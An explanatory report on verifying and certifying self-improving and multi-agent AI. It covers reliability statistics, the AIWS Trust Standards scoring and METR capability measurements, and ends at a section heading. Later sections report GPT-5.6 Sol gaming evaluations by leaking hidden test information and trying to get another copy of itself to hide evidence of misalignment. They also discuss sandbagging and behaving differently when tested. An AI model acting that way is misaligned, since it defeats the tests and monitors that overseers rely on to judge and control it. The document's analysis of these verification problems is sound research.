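# Trust Standards for Self-Improving and Multi-Agent AI Systems: What Verification Would Require

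## Verification and the assumption that a system stays the same

A trust standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of requirements that an AI system must meet before people may rely on it, and a method for checking that it does. The method comes mostly from older branches of engineering, where an assessor examines one version of one system and the result holds until somebody changes that system. This method is poorly suited to two kinds of AI system. A self-improving system makes lasting changes to its own weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), code, prompts, memory or tools to perform better. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents (programs that pursue tasks by taking actions) that affect one another through their actions, whether or not anyone designed them to work together.

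### What a certificate takes for granted

A nuclear power plant has a protection system whose only job is to shut the reactor down when a sensor reports danger, such as a temperature above some limit. Verification means checking, by proof, test or inspection, that this system meets a stated requirement, such as dropping the control rods within two seconds of the signal. Validation means checking that two seconds is fast enough to keep the plant safe. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that verification could in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation rests on assumptions about the system's surroundings, and they regard stating those assumptions as often the most difficult and error-prone part of the whole process.

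Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on the shutdown system for its stated use: test records, proofs about the code, and the analysis of what could go wrong. The system is trustworthy if that reliance is justified. People trust the system if they rely on it, even for bad reasons. Certification is an authority's formal decision, based on the assurance, that a particular version may operate under particular conditions.

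The regulator who signs such a certificate makes three assumptions. The first is that the system stays fixed between assessments, so the software running in June is the software the regulator examined in January. The second is that people make any changes, so somebody knows about each one and can call the assessor back. The third is that the assessor can judge the certified system alone, without predicting what other systems around it will do.

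Self-improvement breaks the assumption that the system stays fixed, since changing is how such a system gets better. It also breaks the assumption that people make the changes, and with it the guarantee that anyone knows of them. The two can come apart. Ordinary software changes all the time, but its vendor writes each update and can report it, and a regulator can build a procedure around such reports. A self-improving system may alter itself in places where nobody thinks to look. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, note that drift in an agent's library of stored skills can change its behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. An assessor who certified the model's weights, and later compared them with the originals, would find no difference. (The Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Standards*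 (2026), a proposed standard, has a similar list of broken assumptions, with the loss of human decision-making as its third item.)

When AI agents operate together, an assessor cannot rely on judging each one alone, because properties verified in the members of a group may not hold for the group as a whole. Engineers learned this long before AI. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failures" for accidents that arise when components interact in unforeseen ways although each meets its requirements. Their examples, some of which also involved a faulty component, include Three Mile Island, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2008 banking collapse. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, gives the example of traffic-light agents and self-driving cars that pursue conflicting goals and make congestion worse.

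Composition does work in some fields. The builders of an aircraft can reason from thousands of verified parts to the whole because they decided which components may affect which, and put barriers where a fault must not spread. When agents with different owners meet on a network, no one has designed the whole system in this way. Their interaction also weakens the assumption that a system stays the same. Even if an agent's own code never changes, its environment changes whenever one of its neighbours does, so a test run last month may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave this month.

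### Three levels at which a system can change itself

Pu and colleagues start from computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition of machine learning, in which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks improves with experience. They then distinguish three things that a self-improving system might alter.

The task policy, *h*, is whatever does the work. In a current system it may be a language model together with its prompts, memory, skills and tools. The inductive bias, *B*, is the set of choices that govern how the policy learns: which data to train on, what objective to pursue, how to run the optimisation. The update function, *U*, revises those choices. It is the updater, the part of the system that proposes and selects changes, and it may itself change. With *E* for new experience and *F* for feedback on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement, one cycle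 reads:

hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where the learning process A runs under the rules Bₜ

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

*U* appears on both sides of the second line because the current updater produces both the next set of learning rules and the next updater, which will govern the cycle after that. Pu and colleagues reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that do this. Many methods that look similar leave their top-level update procedure fixed. Promptbreeder (2023), for example, evolves both its task prompts and the prompts that mutate them, but the procedure that changes the mutation prompts stays as its designers wrote it.

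A coding agent that keeps submitting patches (corrections to a program) without running the tests illustrates all three levels. The task objective, the externally specified acceptance criteria and the resource budget stay fixed in every variant of the example.

In the simplest variant, the agent notices the habit and proposes a new line in its own working prompt: run the tests before submitting. It tries the new prompt on coding tasks that it kept aside for the purpose, the prompt passes, and the agent keeps it. Only *h* has changed. (A reminder that applied to one submission and then vanished would not count, because nothing lasting came of it.)

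In another variant, the agent makes the same diagnosis but edits the prompt that selects its training examples and leaves its working prompt unchanged. The edit makes corrected cases of missed tests appear more often in training. The updater derives this rule by counting failures, and a trial training run shows what kind of policy the rule produces. The agent keeps the rule in *B*.

In the recursive variant, the agent revises the procedure it uses to change selection rules. The old procedure adjusted a single rule according to failure counts, while the new one searches over several candidate rules. To judge the new procedure, the agent runs trial improvement cycles with it and assesses the resulting policies under the same external criteria and total budget. If the procedure passes, it becomes the new *U*.

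The three edits look much alike on disk. Each may be a few lines of text, and Pu and colleagues classify a prompt by its function, so the same file could belong to *h* in one system and to *B* in another. But the edits differ greatly in how easily an assessor can detect a problem. A fresh test of the agent can catch a bad edit to its working prompt. A bad selection rule does not change the agent's behavior until the next training run, and a bad updater may do no harm until it has produced a bad rule and that rule has produced a bad policy. In both of those cases, an assessor who tested only the current version would pass it.

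### Three claims and the evidence for each

The levels of change lead Pu and colleagues to three kinds of claim about trustworthiness, and each takes different evidence.

An update claim is the claim that one accepted change meets the requirements that apply to it. Comparing the system before and after the change can support the claim if the comparison measures the intended ability, not just a convenient score.

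A successor claim is that the property survives in the system's successors, the later versions that inherit its accepted changes. Verifying this claim requires showing that the later version uses what it inherited, and measuring the property again, because later changes can interfere with it. Pu and colleagues state that a property verified for one version needs reassessment when later versions inherit, combine or transform its changes. Under the strict criterion they add for safety, if the protocol forbids the disclosure of private data and version 7 of 20 discloses some, the whole sequence fails, even though the first and last versions pass.

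A meta-improvement claim is that a revised updater produces better updates than the old one. This is the hardest claim to establish because a system can improve for other reasons. For example, making more attempts raises the chance of finding a good candidate, even if the method of generating candidates has not improved. To separate the causes, a researcher has to start two runs from the same state, one with the old updater and one with the revised updater, and compare the resulting versions. Both updaters must stay fixed, and the runs must have the same tasks, permissions and budgets.

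Few studies compare earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with matched budgets. Pu and colleagues cite a review of 114 studies, of which 26 are labeled recursive self-improvement and claim to improve an improvement procedure. Only four of the 26 make this comparison. SICA, a 2025 coding agent that edits its own code, raised its score on 50 software-repair tasks from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 self-edits, which is good evidence that the edits helped on those tasks. The edited agents also wrote the later edits, but the experiment had no run in which the original agent kept doing the editing. It is therefore unclear whether SICA became better at improving itself or only better at repairing software.

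The experiments that Pu and colleagues compare are also short. They ran for 15 self-edits, 20 or 40 rounds of experience, two training cycles or 100 search iterations, and these units can't be converted into one another. Pu and colleagues also find that studies of reused updaters measure gains in ability more directly than whether safety constraints held and human intervention still worked across the same sequence of versions.

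### How much a clean test record supports

Even for a system that never changes, testing supports less than people tend to expect. If the reactor's shutdown software fails on a random demand with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. That rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons remember this formula, for *n* above 30, when they read of a complication rate of zero.

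If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the result supports a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, because software that failed on average once in a thousand demands would pass all 3,000 slightly less than 5% of the time. The 95% describes how reliably the method gives correct bounds over many uses, not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 0.1%.

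The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester would notice a failure. On the last point, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask, whenever researchers report zero events, how thorough their detection methods were, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

The 0.1% limit that three thousand clean trials can support is modest. A limit of one failure in a million takes three million clean trials. For the most serious failures in commercial aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby put the tolerable rate at about one in a billion hours, and they calculate that supporting it by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft reach that level of assurance because engineers understand their design in detail. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if an assessor has examined how a system works and how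 it was built, and is 95% confident that it contains no faults, then the assessor can infer from *n* clean hours that about 10*n* more will probably follow. An airline fleet can then extend its record year by year. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for machine-learned components, whose behaviour comes from training and whose inner workings remain opaque. They add that the year-by-year method depends on the future being like the past, and that software updates are among the things that can break this assumption.

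Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials a week, all without failure, and replaces the system with a changed version every Monday. After a year the record holds 156,000 clean trials, which would support a failure rate below about 0.002% if the system had stayed the same. But the current version has at most 3,000 trials of its own, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1% at best, the same as after the first week. When a version is first installed, it has no trials, so no limit can be set. The year's record does support an average failure rate below about 0.002% across all 52 versions, but that average is compatible with 51 flawless versions followed by one that fails once in a thousand demands. If the system changed every hour, the same testing rate would give each version about 18 trials, and the limit would be roughly 15%.

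It may seem perverse to treat each version as a stranger when it is last week's system with a small edit. Some of the old evidence ought to carry over. How much is a question that Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out for the case of a system that gives way to a supposedly better one. Let the old system's failure probability be a known value *p*, and let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else about the new system, its expected failure probability may be as high as

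1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

With *p* at 0.1% and *c* at 95%, this comes to 5.1%, about fifty times the old figure. Almost all of that comes from the doubt about the comparison, because nothing limits how bad the new system might be if the assessor is wrong. Littlewood and colleagues themselves call this conservatism extreme. A few trials of the new version would soon rule out the worst case, a system that fails every time, but the old record alone can't. Weekly replacement lowers confidence further, since it has to hold along the whole chain. If the assessor is 99% sure that each version is no worse than the one before it, and the weekly doubts are independent, the assessor can be only about 59% sure that none of the 52 replacements in a year made the system worse.

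Littlewood and colleagues also found that when an assessor is certain the new system is better, it is optimistic to reuse the beliefs held about the old system and update them on the new test results, even though treating the two systems as equal seems cautious. In an invented example, the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail one time in ten, and the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail one time in a thousand. A thousand trials without a failure would all but rule out a system that fails one time in ten, so an assessor who used the old beliefs would conclude that the new system is almost certainly perfect. But the tests are less likely to reveal the new system's faults, because those faults cause failures less often. A system that fails one time in a thousand has more than a one-in-three chance of passing all thousand trials.

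When a system fails a test, its developer may fix the fault and restart the count of successful tests from zero. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record and assume that the fix made no difference. If a system patches itself after each failure, judging it only on its clean record since the last patch is therefore less conservative than judging it on its full record.

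Bloomfield and Rushby propose placing little trust in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler systems that can block harmful actions. Engineers can assure some of these simpler systems by conventional means. A guard that stays the same keeps its test record when the AI behind it is replaced, though each new version may present the guard with kinds of cases it has not handled before. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the approach is limited because a guard may need machine learning too, as a guard for a self-driving car does to recognise other vehicles.

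### Supervised improvement and the fully autonomous kind

The definition of recursive self-improvement does not specify who approves the changes. Pu and colleagues note that humans may still approve them, and the experimental systems in their survey have some parts they cannot change. SICA's rule for selecting among its past versions stayed fixed. Dream-RSI rewrites its own strategy for exploring solutions but does not change its evaluator. In industry, by Anthropic's measure, its Claude models led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, under human supervision.

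In such arrangements the system changes, but people can still know about the changes. They can read the log, refuse a change, or send the new version back to the assessor. How useful these checks are depends on whether the reviewers understand what they approve, and on whether the system that runs is the one they approved. Pu and colleagues warn that the running system can differ from the approved one, for instance when stored skills have drifted since the review.

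A fully autonomous loop would propose, judge and install its own changes without anyone's approval. It could also change its updater and its acceptance gate, the check that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. Such a loop remains hypothetical in 2026. Faults found in experiments on supervised systems are a reason to expect trouble in an autonomous loop, which might share them. A clean record under supervision is weaker evidence that an autonomous loop would work well, because the record depended on the supervisors as well as the system.

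## A proposed trust standard and the measurement it depends on

The Boston Global Forum, a Boston think tank profiled by the risk professionals' association GARP (2025), wrote version 1.2 of its AI World Society (AIWS) Trust Standards for AI systems that improve themselves and those that act in groups. The Forum and AIWS, also known as the AI Wisdom Society, released the text together in June 2026, according to Boston Global Forum's *Self-Improving AI Is Coming. Can Trust Keep Up?* (2026). The standards are a private proposal, and no law requires developers to follow them.

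Nobody appears to have used the scheme yet. Boston Global Forum (2026) launched the rating at its centre in February. A month later, the organisation's *AIWS Trust Architecture* (2026) listed events that would show the scheme was being adopted, including a first pilot in Hanoi in 2026 and a first government citing AIWS standards in its legislation, and stated that none had happened. The June release notice named no rated system and no authority that had adopted the standards. No public evidence of either has appeared since, though a small pilot could have gone unreported.

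The text still deserves a close reading. It starts from the same broken assumptions as any attempt to certify a changing system, and its rules include numbers and deadlines, so a reader can work out their effects.

### What the standards require

Eight core standards cover topics found in other AI frameworks, such as safety, privacy, security and incident reporting. Standards 9 to 13 add requirements for systems that can modify themselves, systems at the frontier of capability, and many systems acting together.

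Standard 9 requires that people be able to oversee, correct, interrupt and shut down the system at all times, and that every cycle of self-modification preserve that ability. The system may not alter the control mechanisms, and it must have neither the incentive nor the capacity to resist, disable or deceive its overseers.

Standard 10 introduces a capability ceiling, the highest level of ability at which assessors have examined and approved the system. Any change in ability must be made known and lead to a new assessment, whether a person or the system itself caused it. Boston Global Forum treats concealing a capability as the most serious violation because it defeats every other safeguard.

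Standard 11 permits self-improvement, but a system needs explicit human authorisation and an independent review before it begins recursive self-improvement beyond its ceiling. The record must include the objectives and expected gains of each proposed improvement and an audit trail of every cycle. Standard 12 requires assessors to examine groups of systems as well as single ones, and to consider issues such as hidden cooperation, converging goals and failures that cascade from one system to the next. Standard 13 sets up a registry that lists each frontier system's verified identity, rating, capability ceiling and history of changes. A "Trust Passport" would let other countries and institutions recognise the rating.

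Under the Non-Extrapolation Principle, a rating certifies a system only at the capability it had when assessors examined it. If the system exceeds its ceiling, the rating lapses until someone verifies the system again. Reliability mathematics supports this caution, since Littlewood and colleagues showed that an old system's record alone provides very little evidence about its replacement.

The Pace Principle holds that a system's capability may not grow faster than people can verify its trustworthiness. If it does, that growth has to slow down, and the assessors are not required to work faster.

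Monitoring is supposed to reveal when either principle applies. The running system would continuously report data such as failures, near misses, policy violations and how often people override its decisions, and automated probes would test it frequently. The results would feed a live score. If that score fell below a threshold, the displayed rating would drop provisionally and a new assessment would begin. The monitor must also watch for unexpected new abilities, signs of recursive self-improvement, coordination among agents, deception and attempts to evade oversight, but the Forum specifies no measurable signal for these frontier conditions. Some of the signals it does specify are ambiguous. For example, a falling override rate may mean that the system makes fewer mistakes or that its human supervisors have stopped paying attention.

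A Trusted Pause is an emergency halt to the scaling or deployment of frontier systems that several parties agree on in advance. Participation is voluntary, and the only penalty for refusing is reputational damage. That is a weak basis for a pause when industry leaders disagree about whether to slow down at all, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

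### How a system gets its rating

Assessors give each core standard three scores from 0 to 10. Design (D) measures whether the developer built the system correctly to meet the standard, Operation (O) whether the system meets it in actual use, and Evidence (E) whether independent, verifiable evidence supports the assessment. The score for a standard is

S = 0.25D + 0.35O + 0.40E

The overall rating is the weighted sum of the eight scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

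| Core standard | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and reliability | 16% |
| 2. Transparency and explainability | 13% |
| 3. Accountability and human oversight | 15% |
| 4. Privacy and data dignity | 12% |
| 5. Security and resilience | 12% |
| 6. Fairness, truthfulness and information integrity | 14% |
| 7. Monitoring and continuous assurance | 10% |
| 8. Incident reporting and learning | 8% |

The rating then places the system in a tier.

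| Tier | Rating | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Trusted | 80–100 | Deployment in all domains |
| T2, Conditionally Trusted | 60–79 | Deployment with conditions, and an improvement plan within 90 days |
| T3, Under Remediation | 40–59 | Non-critical uses only, and a corrective plan within six months |
| T4, Not Trusted | 0–39 | No deployment |

Suppose a hospital's appointment-booking system scores 6 on every indicator. Each standard then scores 0.25 × 6 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.40 × 6 = 6. The weights add up to 100%, so the rating is 60, which places the system in the second-highest tier, "Conditionally Trusted". But the scoring guide describes a score of 5 or 6 as "Adequate but Unverified", meaning that the system appears to meet the standard but no independent verification is available. A system can therefore reach this tier without independent verification, even though such verification is presented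 as the main determinant of the score. The system in this example only just qualifies. If an assessor lowered its design score for incident reporting from 6 to 5, the rating would fall to 59.8 and the system would drop to T3.

A strict assessor could object that the Evidence score measures independent verification and so should never reach 6 without it. On that reading, the booking system might get 6 for design, 6 for operation and 0 for evidence, so each standard would score 3.6 and the rating would be 36, "Not Trusted". The guide permits both readings, which put the same system two tiers apart. A third-party auditor checks the evidence scores as part of the assessment procedure, and a competent auditor would probably catch the problem. But the Forum sets no minimum evidence score for ordinary uses.

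Weighted sums also let strength in one area offset weakness in another. A system that scored 0 on the safety and reliability indicators and 10 on all the others would rate 84 and count as fully trusted. The Forum partly addressed this problem by requiring scores of at least 7 on each of the safety, accountability and fairness indicators in high-risk contexts such as elections, emergency healthcare and judicial decisions. A system that misses any of these minimums drops to T3 whatever its total. The booking system would fail this requirement if the hospital used it to triage emergencies.

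### What the gates change

A self-improving or frontier system must "demonstrably and independently" satisfy both Standards 9 and 10 to rise above T3, though neither standard counts toward the total. Such a system falls to T4 if investigators confirm that it has concealed a capability.

If the booking system could rewrite its own scheduling code and all its scores stayed at 6, its total would still be 60. But it would be in T3, and the hospital could use it only for non-critical work, because nobody independent has verified that people can still control the system after each rewrite or that its abilities stay below the ceiling. Raising every score to 9 would bring the total to 90 but leave the system in T3. The gates therefore prevent an unverified self-improving system from reaching T2 on its scores alone.

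They do this by relying entirely on two requirements for which the Forum gives no test, threshold or scoring guide. Standard 9 is especially demanding because the assessor must show that a system lacks any incentive or capacity to deceive its overseers. An assessor can test whether a system obeys a shutdown command by issuing the command many times, but ruling out deception would require understanding the system's inner workings, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for machine-learned components. An assessor who took Standard 9 literally would have to fail every advanced system. A more lenient assessor would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and two laboratories could decide differently.

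Standard 10 drops a system to T4 only when its concealment of an ability is confirmed, so a system that conceals an ability well enough to avoid detection keeps its tier.

Standards 11 to 13 have no scores and no gates. The overall rating covers the first eight standards, and the gates cover the ninth and tenth. A developer could therefore ignore the rules on recursive improvement, group behaviour and registration without any direct effect on the rating. This gap is serious for groups of agents, because Standard 12 is the only one that deals with them directly. If two rated trading agents began to cooperate in secret, the monitor should detect it and trigger a new assessment of each. But that assessment would score each agent on the same eight standards, and both could pass.

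The gap also matters for edits to the updater, which may do no harm until later versions. A rule that reacts to changes in capability will miss such an edit. Standard 11 would catch it if the developer disclosed it, but breaking Standard 11 costs nothing in the rating. (The Forum also requires every cycle of self-improvement to preserve the values of "Love, Creativity, Nobility, and Wisdom". It does not explain how anyone would check.)

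### A rating that lapses faster than assessors can renew it

A full assessment takes 16 weeks. It starts with four weeks of self-assessment by the organisation that deploys the system. An accredited laboratory then spends six weeks auditing the code and reviewing logs, a third-party auditor spends four weeks checking the evidence, and a panel takes two weeks to settle the score. The certificate is valid for a year, but a self-improving system's rating lapses if any change in capability is detected.

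If such a system improves noticeably every 20 weeks and each renewal takes the full 16 weeks, it will hold a valid rating for only four weeks out of every 20. If it improves every month, it will never hold one. Leading developers already improve their models at about this speed with people directing the work. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three successive unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly the time that a single assessment would take.

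The best reply on the Forum's behalf is that the lapse is deliberate. Its governing rule for recursive improvement is that a system may improve only as fast as verification can keep pace, so a system that changes every month should not have a rating. The developer can comply by keeping the approved version in service while an isolated copy improves, then submitting the copy for assessment about every six months. The Forum also does not state that re-verification must repeat the full 16-week process. A shorter procedure might suffice for small changes, especially if assessors approved the plan for those changes in advance, as medical regulators do.

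This reply is possible because the text's rules on when a rating lapses conflict. Under the Non-Extrapolation Principle, the rating lapses when a system crosses its ceiling. Under the rules for gates, it lapses on any detected change in capability, even one far below the ceiling. The general assessment procedure refers to "major" changes. The first rule is the most workable because a system could improve freely within limits that assessors had already approved. It also avoids a bad incentive, because if every detected improvement suspended the rating, operators who wanted to stay in business would have a reason not to look hard for improvements.

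The Pace Principle is harder to apply, because it compares two rates and the Forum gives no unit for either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports. The estimate used Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Suppose that assessors could only just keep up with the earlier rate. To return to that rate, Anthropic would have to slow down by between a third and nearly two-thirds. The estimate is also difficult for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers.

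### Whether anyone can measure a capability ceiling

The proposed standard depends on assessors being able to measure how capable a system is, so they can tell when it has passed the ceiling it was approved for. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure general ability at long tasks with a single number.

To find it, METR gives an AI agent a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, for which it has estimated how long a skilled person would need. The agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half. With *t* for the length of a task, *h* for the horizon and *b* for the steepness of the curve, its usual form is

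P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do everything a person does in two hours. Unlike most real work, the tasks are self-contained and have results that a program can score. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so they probably took longer than someone who knew the project would.

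A 50% horizon is also a poor ceiling because it is a midpoint. If *b* is set to 1 for simplicity, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and still succeed at about 1% of tasks that take a person 200 hours. If those successes were due to luck alone, an operator who let the model try a 200-hour task a hundred times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice, luck is only part of the explanation. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator who wrote "two hours" into a registry would therefore be approving a system that already did some much longer tasks reliably.

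The evidence is thinnest at the top of the range, where a ceiling for an advanced system would lie. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of these and estimated the rest. The intervals were therefore wide, running from 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

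Changing the tasks also changes the measured horizon. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes on the old collection to 214 on the new one, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. A monitor that took these figures at face value would have reported a large gain in GPT-5's capability, and GPT-5's rating would have lapsed.

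Statisticians and amateurs have since re-examined METR's numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The author, a blogger, could not test one possible bias, that METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks. If the result holds, forecasters can still use the trend, because an error that shifts every point by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The result is of little help to regulators enforcing a ceiling, because the same error could determine whether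 a system is above or below it.

Equal ratios between horizons do not mean equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and instead fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range differ little in difficulty for an AI system. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The rate of growth that the Pace Principle requires thus depends on which scale the assessor uses.

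### Three horizons for one model

METR faced much greater difficulties than these in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tasks, the model cheated by hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

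METR then had to decide what a cheating attempt counts as, and the answer determined the result.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows because it did not try. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Leaving the attempts out avoids choosing between these, but it discards several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits, and without them almost nothing constrained the upper end of the interval. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

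The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR had estimated that the horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, and at that rate a 24-fold difference corresponds to about 20 months of progress. For comparison, METR had given the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, which is wide but usable.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had an approved ceiling of 24 hours, it would probably be within that ceiling on METR's standard method, although the interval extends to 40 hours. On either of the other methods, it would exceed the ceiling and its rating would lapse. The Forum does not say how assessors should count cheating, so the same test data would support either decision. The standard method may also be the wrong one for this purpose. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment takes skill, and a regulator worried about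 an AI system escaping its limits has reason to count that skill as a capability.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement was sensible, and it shows a more practical way to set a ceiling. An assessor who can't say whether a model's horizon is 11 hours or 71 may still be able to say that it cannot run a research programme by itself. But inferring one model's ability from the trend of earlier models is a form of extrapolation, which the Forum's first principle rules out as a basis for trust. Such judgements will also become less secure as models get closer to the threshold.

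METR has since changed its tests, and in November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Still, the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, came out borderline above METR's bar, whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

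Longer tasks may raise the highest level METR can measure, but a person has to judge the results of the open-ended ones. The Forum's live monitor relies on frequent automated probes, and no automated probe can yet determine whether a research plan is good. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on open-ended tasks will remain hard to establish.

OpenAI found that its models do worse on real work from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection, Newsroom America reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He acknowledges that Anthropic has not released comparable data. If he is right, a ceiling in METR's hours would overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, though it might still be about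 right for hacking, where a program can check whether an attack has worked.

### Models that recognise a test

Besides the tasks and the scoring, the model itself may be a source of error if it can tell that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial "situational awareness", or knowledge of its own circumstances, and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that does this could behave well only when it thinks somebody is checking. It could also sandbag, which means deliberately failing at tasks it can do.

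Suppose a model can complete 90% of a set of 20-hour tasks but lowers its success rate to 10% whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it will complete 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18% of the tasks. The assessor will conclude that its horizon is well below 20 hours and approve a matching ceiling.

Deliberate underperformance would harm a scheme built on ceilings more than the cheating METR reported in GPT-5.6 Sol, which inflated the model's apparent ability. METR reported no deliberate underperformance by that model. An honest success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do it this time. A ceiling is a claim about what a system cannot do, so it rests entirely on failures and on the assumption that the system was trying. A rating that lapses after every detected improvement makes this worse by giving any system or developer trying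 to keep the rating a reason to hide improvements.

Test recognition weakens evidence about safety in a similar way. Three thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1% only if the trials resemble real use. If the model recognises 99% of them as tests and behaves differently in those, only about 30 trials are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and they support only a failure rate below roughly 10%. The assessor usually does not know how many tests the model recognised, so cannot correct the figure.

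The Forum anticipated some of this. Its monitoring scheme uses randomised, independent probes and counts evidence that a system has gamed a measurement as a violation of Standard 9. Random timing prevents a system from behaving well only when it expects a probe, but it does not help if the probe looks artificial, with an invented company, a suspiciously convenient password and colleagues who never reply. Drawing probes from real work would make them harder to spot.

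The rule on gaming would at least have let an assessor reach a verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessor could have left the horizon unresolved, found that the model cheated on its tests, and kept it out of the top two tiers for that reason alone. The rule is probably the scheme's strongest feature, since it does not require an exact measure of ability. However, it applies only to cheating that somebody detects. METR was fairly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. A model that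 had learned to hide such things would pass the Forum's rule on gaming.

METR considers it impossible to rule this out with conventional pre-release testing, because ruling it out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. The Forum's procedure includes six weeks of code audit and log review, which come closer to such access than outside probes do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the useful information came from OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal use and its willingness to share incidents. METR could also read the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI had avoided training the model to make that reasoning look better. The Forum does not require developers to provide or protect any of these.

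## Proving a change safe before making it: the Gödel machine

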